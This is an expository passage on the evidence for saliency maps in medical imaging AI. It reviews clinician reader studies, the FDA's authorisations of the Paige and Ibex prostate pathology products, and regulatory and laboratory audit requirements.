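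Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees a collarbone highlighted may conclude that the model is using the wrong evidence, or that the map is inaccurate. The second conclusion is often reasonable, because even accurate classifiers frequently have off-target maps. The participants also had little chance to learn how the maps behaved. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a series of only six AI predictions.

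Radiologists might have reacted differently, since they know better which parts of a radiograph matter for each disease. A survey also has no consequences for patients, so the participants may have been less careful than they would be at work.

The extra 1.5 points of accuracy that heatmaps added with the accurate model don't show that the maps helped clinicians judge individual predictions. A map can improve accuracy just by making clinicians agree with a good model more often. Suppose clinicians and a model disagree on 100 cases, and either the clinicians or the model is right in each. If the model is right in 70 of them, and seeing a map leads the clinicians to switch to the model's answer in 20 at random, they correct 14 errors and make six new ones, a net gain of eight. If a biased model is right in only 30 of the disagreements, the same 20 switches correct six errors and add 14, a net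 loss of eight.

A map that helped clinicians tell correct predictions from wrong ones would improve their accuracy with both models. A trial therefore has to include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately.

### Three radiologists and 160 radiographs

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), Wollek, Graf and colleagues asked a radiologist with more than ten years' experience and two residents to look for pneumothorax in 160 chest radiographs, 110 of which showed it. The three readers judged each image first with a vision transformer's prediction and then again with a saliency map. The study included many wrong predictions.

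Seventy of the maps came from Grad-CAM and 70 from TMME, which combines attention from several layers with gradients for the chosen class. The researchers made ten more from outlines of the pneumothorax and ten from random patterns.

The table pools the three readers and all the maps. The figures for wrong predictions are the totals minus the results for correct predictions.

| Model's prediction | Readers right before the map | Readers right after the map |
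|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, correct | 162 of 210 (77.1%) | 165 of 210 (78.6%) |
| Pneumothorax missed | 49 of 120 (40.8%) | 51 of 120 (42.5%) |
| No pneumothorax, correct | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | 56 of 60 (93.3%) |
| False alarm | 70 of 90 (77.8%) | 70 of 90 (77.8%) |

The readers did much worse on pneumothoraces that the model had missed. The model's output may have misled them, or those images may have been difficult for both people and the model. Readings without AI would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

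The maps made little difference. Readers made five more correct detections in 330 readings with the maps, but this may be due to a second look at the image, since they always saw it without the map first. The number of false alarms did not change overall, and there was no sign that the maps led readers to reject correct predictions. However, individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and three readers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

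The radiologists also rated how useful each map was. When the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, they found the attention maps useful in 47 of 90 ratings and the Grad-CAM maps in 46 of 90. For false alarms, the figures were 19 of 45 and 12 of 45. A "useful" rating for a false alarm is hard to interpret, because the map might have exposed the mistake or made it more convincing.

The random maps could have shown whether readers notice when a map has nothing to do with the model, but the results combine them with the maps based on outlines. Readers found these artificial maps useful in 19 of 30 ratings for correct detections and 4 of 30 for missed ones.

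### What a preference for Grad-CAM++ shows

Pathologists' opinions of saliency maps are easier to collect than evidence of how the maps affect their decisions. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked 15 pathologists at the University Hospital of Augsburg to compare five explanation methods on a model for Gleason grading, which classifies prostate cancer by its growth pattern. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of ten slides.

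Clinicians ranked Grad-CAM++, which is designed to pick up several occurrences of the same class, first in 65.9% of evaluations, and Grad-CAM came second overall. On a five-point scale, Grad-CAM++ scored 3.95 for marking the regions of interest, compared with 3.30 for plain gradient maps. It scored 3.52 for precision, compared with about 2.9 each for plain gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which produce much finer patterns.

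This shows which maps the pathologists found clear and plausible, but not which were faithful to the model, because nobody covered the highlighted tissue to see whether the prediction changed. Broad highlighted patches may simply be easier to read than scattered pixels.

The study's software displayed two kinds of overlay for each method, a general one and one for each Gleason grade. For Grad-CAM, the general overlay was accidentally inverted, so it highlighted the regions that should have been least prominent. Grad-CAM still ranked second of the five methods, which Manz and colleagues take as a sign that pathologists prefer broad regions. The pathologists may have relied mostly on the grade-specific overlays, which they preferred for Grad-CAM in 33 of the 44 evaluations, so the result doesn't prove that they approved of inverted maps. But a ranking that places a method second when one of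 its two kinds of overlay is inverted is a poor guide to faithfulness.

The study also can't show whether the maps help pathologists catch mistakes, because the researchers chose slides that the model generally graded accurately. In 29 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 they agreed that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy. Extra trust in an accurate model is harmless, but the study gives no reason to think the pathologists would have trusted an inaccurate model less.

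Some participants had trouble telling the model's classification from its explanation. Red in the general overlay meant high relevance, but pathologists usually took it to mean malignant tissue. Someone who reads a saliency map as a map of cancer will see highlighting on healthy tissue as a diagnostic error, even when the model has labelled the slide correctly. Different colours and a short explanation might keep some pathologists from wrongly rejecting the model's output.

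### Benefits and harms in other reader studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most used heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the image, and 33 had ten clinicians or fewer. For each outcome, the table shows the results of the studies that measured it explicitly.

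| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually increased trust, but few researchers checked what happened when that trust was misplaced. In one of the two negative safety studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Some studies of diagnostic decisions found that explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, as would happen if explanations simply persuaded clinicians to agree with the model.

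The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions also overstate the benefit of maps, because some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. One result the review counts as positive comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

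In the only study that tested heatmaps during live clinical work, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps from an accurate model. They did not change their diagnoses, so the correct maps had no measurable benefit, and wrong ones would presumably have done little harm.

Other kinds of explanation had somewhat better results. In one study, explanations based on examples raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both positive safety results came from systems designed to prevent uncritical acceptance. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as opposing sides do in court. These designs give the clinician a reason to consider that the model may be wrong, whereas a heatmap usually comes with a single label. However, in a study of 28 clinicians and breast cancer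 diagnosis, adding more explanation made the system harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

### False hope for one patient, faults across many

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows where the model found evidence but not what the evidence was. Heat on a lung could reflect the texture of an infection, the edge of the heart or an irrelevant difference in brightness, and a doctor will tend to assume that the model used the feature a doctor would have looked for. The map can also misrepresent how the model reached its result. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended testing the model thoroughly, both at the hospital that developed it and elsewhere, instead of relying on explanations to make it safe.

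Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, and explainability recommended but not essential. Innani and colleagues themselves don't think every system needs explanations, but they value them for building trust, analysing failures and checking whether a model's predictions fit established knowledge of the disease.

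The strongest reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that examining maps across many cases can reveal a model's faults, even if a single map can't settle a diagnosis. In the pneumothorax study, both kinds of map highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax on some images. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so a tube often appears on radiographs of patients whose pneumothorax has already been found. The radiologists said afterwards that the maps had helped them understand the model's strengths and weaknesses, including its reliance on the tubes.

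Yet the maps did not improve their overall results on the model's false alarms. Learning that a model relies on chest tubes is useful to a developer, who can change the training data, and to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular patient has a pneumothorax, because a patient with a tube may still have one and the radiologist has to look for the air either way.

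For individual decisions, the reader evidence mostly supports Ghassemi and colleagues. Clinicians in the vignette trial did not use heat outside the lungs to reject bad advice, and the pneumothorax readers hardly changed their answers. But these studies tested particular heatmaps on people with little training in reading them. Training, or explanations designed to encourage doubt, might still produce better results, and none of the studies directly tested pathologists reading maps of wrong predictions.

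The evidence for using maps to find faults comes more from researchers and developers than from clinicians at work. A model's reliance on a chest tube is also easy to recognise, because the tube is a visible object in a definite place. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations didn't help users who didn't already know which artificial signal to look for, and a hospital's staining would be at least as hard to spot as the blurred backgrounds they tested. A suspicious pattern across many maps is a good reason to run a covering test or try the model at another hospital, but a set of plausible maps doesn't show that the model is sound.

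Most of these studies measured how readily clinicians accept wrong predictions. Few provide much evidence on how often clinicians reject correct predictions because the map looks wrong. To measure both mistakes in pathology, researchers could show pathologists correct and wrong predictions with on-target and off-target maps in every combination. They could then compare these pathologists' decisions with those of pathologists who see only the prediction or no AI output at all. If off-target maps led pathologists to reject correct predictions as often as wrong ones, the maps would be making them more sceptical but no better at finding errors.

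## What approved products and rules require of the map

Pathologists in the United States can already use software that marks suspected cancer on a slide. Paige Prostate marks a single point on a prostate biopsy, and Ibex's Galen Second Read colours the tissue that is likely to contain cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised both after reviewing studies that compared the marked places with pathologists' outlines. But these marks are meant to show where cancer is likely, whereas a saliency map is meant to show which tissue raised the model's score. FDA's rule for this kind of software sets detailed requirements for locating suspected disease but none for explaining a score.

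### One point on a biopsy

FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021 and explained why in its *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*, which the medical-software consultancy Innolitics reproduces online. The pathologist reads the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis before switching the software on. If the software classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks the location with the highest probability of cancer. Otherwise it marks no location.

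The developers took their training labels, "cancer" or "benign", from the pathology report for each slide. Such a label doesn't show where the cancer is, so the location needed its own test. Paige used 728 slides from different patients. Of these, 311 had cancer, and nearly half of the cancers measured 0.5 mm or less. Three pathologists who had not seen the software's results outlined the cancer in image sections cropped from the slides, and the reference combined annotations from at least two of them. A point counted as correct if it lay within a set distance of the outlined tissue. The mammography study also allowed a margin, of 5 mm.

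| Slide | Software's result | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Suspicious, point in the right place | 294 |
| Cancer | Suspicious, point in the wrong place | 8 |
| Cancer | Not suspicious | 9 |
| Benign | Not suspicious | 392 |
| Benign | Suspicious | 25 |

The study counted the eight misplaced points as missed cancers, even though the labels were right. This lowered the sensitivity from 97.1% to 94.5%. The strict scoring makes sense for software that sends a pathologist to one spot, because a pathologist who finds healthy tissue there may dismiss the warning and overlook the cancer elsewhere.

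The 25 false alarms were on slides without cancer, so there was no lesion to compare the point with. FDA's summary attributes them to blurred scans, pen marks and other artefacts. This shows that ink can still mislead an authorised product, though it doesn't prove that the network had learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. The software also correctly cleared a smaller share of benign slides from outside laboratories (91.9%) than from the hospital that supplied the training slides (96.7%).

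In a separate study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides. With the software, their sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, and their specificity did not change significantly. They read each slide without the software and then immediately again with it, so part of the gain may come from the second look. No group saw the label without the point, so the study can't show whether the location helped.

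### A map in sixteen colours

The FDA cleared Galen Second Read in January 2025. The product is now called Ibex Prostate Detect, according to Clarke (2025), in *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic*. It checks biopsies that a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign. For each slide it flags, it shows a cancer score and a heatmap that the pathologist can fade or switch off.

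Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* reproduces FDA's account of how the software makes the map. One model finds the tissue and excludes out-of-focus areas. A second model gives each remaining pixel a probability of cancer. Pixels below 0.25 stay transparent, and the rest get one of 16 fixed colours from blue to red. Unlike a rescaled Grad-CAM map, this map stays blue on a slide with only weak evidence of cancer.

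To test the location, three pathologists independently outlined cancer on 40 slides without seeing the software's results. They worked within one region per slide, which another pathologist had chosen as representative, and a pixel counted as cancer if at least two of the three had marked it. Cancer was outlined on 31 slides and not on the other nine.

The study reported the map's sensitivity, here the share of the outlined cancer that it colours, and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the coloured area that is cancer. For a single slide, these two numbers determine the intersection over union:

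$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}}=\frac{1}{\text{PPV}}+\frac{1}{\text{sensitivity}}-1$$

The table gives the study's averages for several cutoffs. The last column shows the IoU of a slide that had exactly these two values.

| Colours counted | Sensitivity | PPV | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (probability of 0.25 or more) | 98.7% | 31.4% | 0.31 |
| 0.53 or more | 90.2% | 55.4% | 0.52 |
| 0.77 or more | 74.4% | 82.1% | 0.64 |
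| 0.86 or more | 56.9% | 94.9% | 0.55 |
| Warmest colour only (0.95 or more) | 25.0% | 99.6% | 0.25 |

On average, less than a third of the coloured area was cancer, partly because the nine slides without outlined cancer each counted as a PPV of zero. The average for the other 31 slides works out at about 40%, so most of the coloured area still lay outside the outlines. That is acceptable for the full map, which Ibex meant to leave almost no cancer uncoloured. Ibex meant the warmest colour, by contrast, to mark tissue that is almost certainly cancer. It appeared on 27 of the 31 slides with outlined cancer and none of the other nine, but covered only a quarter of the cancer on average.

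An IoU would have hidden this difference, since it is low for both the full map and the warmest colour. Quoting only one of the other numbers is also misleading. A Business Wire press release advertises a PPV of 99.6% for "cancer heatmap accuracy", but that figure applies only to the warmest colour. A pathologist who applied it to the whole map would trust the blue areas far too much.

FDA (2025) also summarises two studies of the product's effect on diagnosis. In the first, the software analysed 347 cases that pathologists had originally diagnosed as benign. It flagged 81.0% of the slides that did contain cancer and left 91.6% of the benign slides unflagged. Cases averaged about 17 slides, so 53% of the benign cases had at least one false flag.

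In the second study, 12 pathologists read slides and then reviewed those the software had flagged. They had missed cancer in 113 readings and corrected 41 of these. They also changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign readings to wrong ones. One pathologist corrected eight of nine missed cancers but changed 11 of 86 correct readings, while two others together corrected none of their 11 misses and changed only one correct reading. Readers evidently differed in how readily they followed the software, although they didn't all read the same cases. FDA's summary suggests that extra stains could catch some of the new false positives. As in the Paige study, no group saw the flag without the location.

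### Location as output, map as explanation

If Ibex's map colours healthy tissue red, the map is wrong, and comparing it with a good outline of the cancer is enough to show the error. A Grad-CAM map that highlights healthy tissue may be accurate, because the model may rely on that tissue. Only a test that changes the tissue can show whether it does. Pathologists in the Augsburg study mistakenly took red on a relevance map to mean cancer, which is what red means on Ibex's map.

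However, a correct location doesn't show why the software marked it. In the lymph-node patch, a product could mark the metastasis correctly while relying mostly on the hospital's stain. The localisation studies for Paige and Ibex would not have detected this, because they compared positions and did not test which tissue features produced them.

Some products have no location to validate. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* describes authorised software that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. A pathologist cannot outline a ten-year risk the way they would outline a tumour, so a heatmap for such an estimate could only be an explanation.

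### What the law asks for

Both prostate products fall under the same US regulation, 21 CFR 864.3750, which Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces. Manufacturers must describe how they tested the software's outputs, such as image overlays and heatmaps. They must show that the software locates suspicious regions accurately, for instance to within a distance fixed in advance, and that its results are consistent across scanners and sites. They must also compare pathologists' performance with and without the software. On the label, they must describe situations in which the software may fail and instruct users to combine it with a complete standard examination of the slide.

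The regulation does not require a product to show a map, or require a manufacturer that shows one to cover the highlighted tissue and measure the change in the score. None of the five documents FDA listed for the Ibex decision is about explanations. Three are FDA guidance documents, on software documentation, cybersecurity and off-the-shelf software, and two are technical standards, on software life cycles and the evaluation of yes-or-no tests.

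As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require a saliency map or set a standard of faithfulness for one.

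These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

Innani and colleagues conclude that neither FDA nor the European CE-marking process specifies how much evidence an explanation needs. Developers and reviewers therefore don't know what evidence a submission should include. FDA does have detailed rules on localisation, but they concern the position of suspected disease, not the reasons for a score.

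### Recommendations from experts

*ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* sets out the consensus of the European Society for Medical Oncology's expert panel on biomarkers, which are measurable signs used to guide cancer care. The panel considered three things essential: performance, generalisability and ground truth, meaning a sound reference to test the output against. It classed fairness as recommended, and Innani and colleagues report that explainability was too.

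The framework covers AI that measures an established biomarker, AI that predicts a known biomarker indirectly, and new biomarkers for a patient's prognosis or response to treatment. The reference for judging these biomarkers is often a laboratory result or the patient's later outcome, so an outline of the tumour may be irrelevant. By this standard, an off-target map would not disqualify a biomarker that predicts the reference well at several hospitals, although the model might still rely on a shortcut present at all of them.

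Innani and colleagues would require more evidence about explanations as the risk of the application rises:

| Risk | Evidence for the explanation |
|---|---|
| Low, such as pre-screening slides | Visual inspection of maps may be enough |
| Moderate | Numerical attribution, with tests of faithfulness |
| High | Several methods, with tests of robustness across sites |

The proposal also includes standard reporting templates and trained reviewers. It would fill a gap, but its example of a low-risk use, pre-screening, is debatable. Pre-screening carries little risk if a pathologist still reads every slide, but if the software decides which slides go unread, a missed cancer may go unnoticed. Visually inspecting maps that look plausible would offer little protection against that.

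### Recording and escalating disagreements

Innani and colleagues recommend that pathologists be able to override software with one click and no extra work. The diagnostic report should record the disagreement, and the override should trigger a review. An audit trail should let quality staff or regulators reconstruct the case, and monitoring of the model should include these disagreements.

Paige and Ibex both have the pathologist make a diagnosis before seeing the software's output. A laboratory can save this first diagnosis with the software's label, score and map, the final diagnosis, and the reason for any change. It should also record the scanner and software version. With Ibex's product, the pathologist can confirm a flag, reject it or seek more information, but may document the diagnosis in a separate laboratory system. In that case, the laboratory has to link the two records.

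Disagreements about the label need separate entries from disagreements about the location, because a correct label can come with a misplaced mark.

| Pathologist's finding | What to record | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, but not at the marked place | Correct label, wrong location | Re-examine the marked tissue for a second tumour |
| No cancer on a flagged slide | Rejected flag, and what lies under the mark (ink, blur, inflammation) | Request a stain or a second opinion if in doubt |
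| Cancer on an unflagged slide | Missed cancer, with no map to review | Check the scan quality and inform the manufacturer |

A log of rejected maps would leave out the misses in the last row, because neither product shows a location on a slide it classifies as benign. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged slides would help find these misses, as well as errors that the pathologist and the software share.

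Individual disagreements are expected. At the slide-level specificity in Ibex's study, 1,000 benign slides would produce about 84 false flags. If flags were independent, the standard deviation would be about nine, but false flags tend to cluster in the same cases, so the real variation is larger. A rise to 150 would still be a good reason to check for a change in staining, scanning or software. The laboratory could also track the software's scores, since in chest radiographs confidence was a better guide to errors than the map.

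If the pattern persists, the laboratory should take its records to the manufacturer. In its clearance letter for the Ibex product, FDA reminds the company of its duties to report adverse events, deal with nonconforming products and take corrective action. Repeated misplaced heatmaps may indicate a fault that only the manufacturer can fix, even though a misplaced heatmap is not necessarily an adverse event.

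Laboratories can also run some checks themselves. Innani and colleagues note that perturbation methods work on closed commercial models because they need only the input and the output. If false flags keep appearing on ink, a technician can clean the glass, rescan the slide and see whether the flag disappears. The technician should first rescan the slide uncleaned as a control, because a flag can disappear even when the slide hasn't changed. In Ibex's repeatability study, two of 38 benign slides lost their flag on a second scan with the same scanner and operator.
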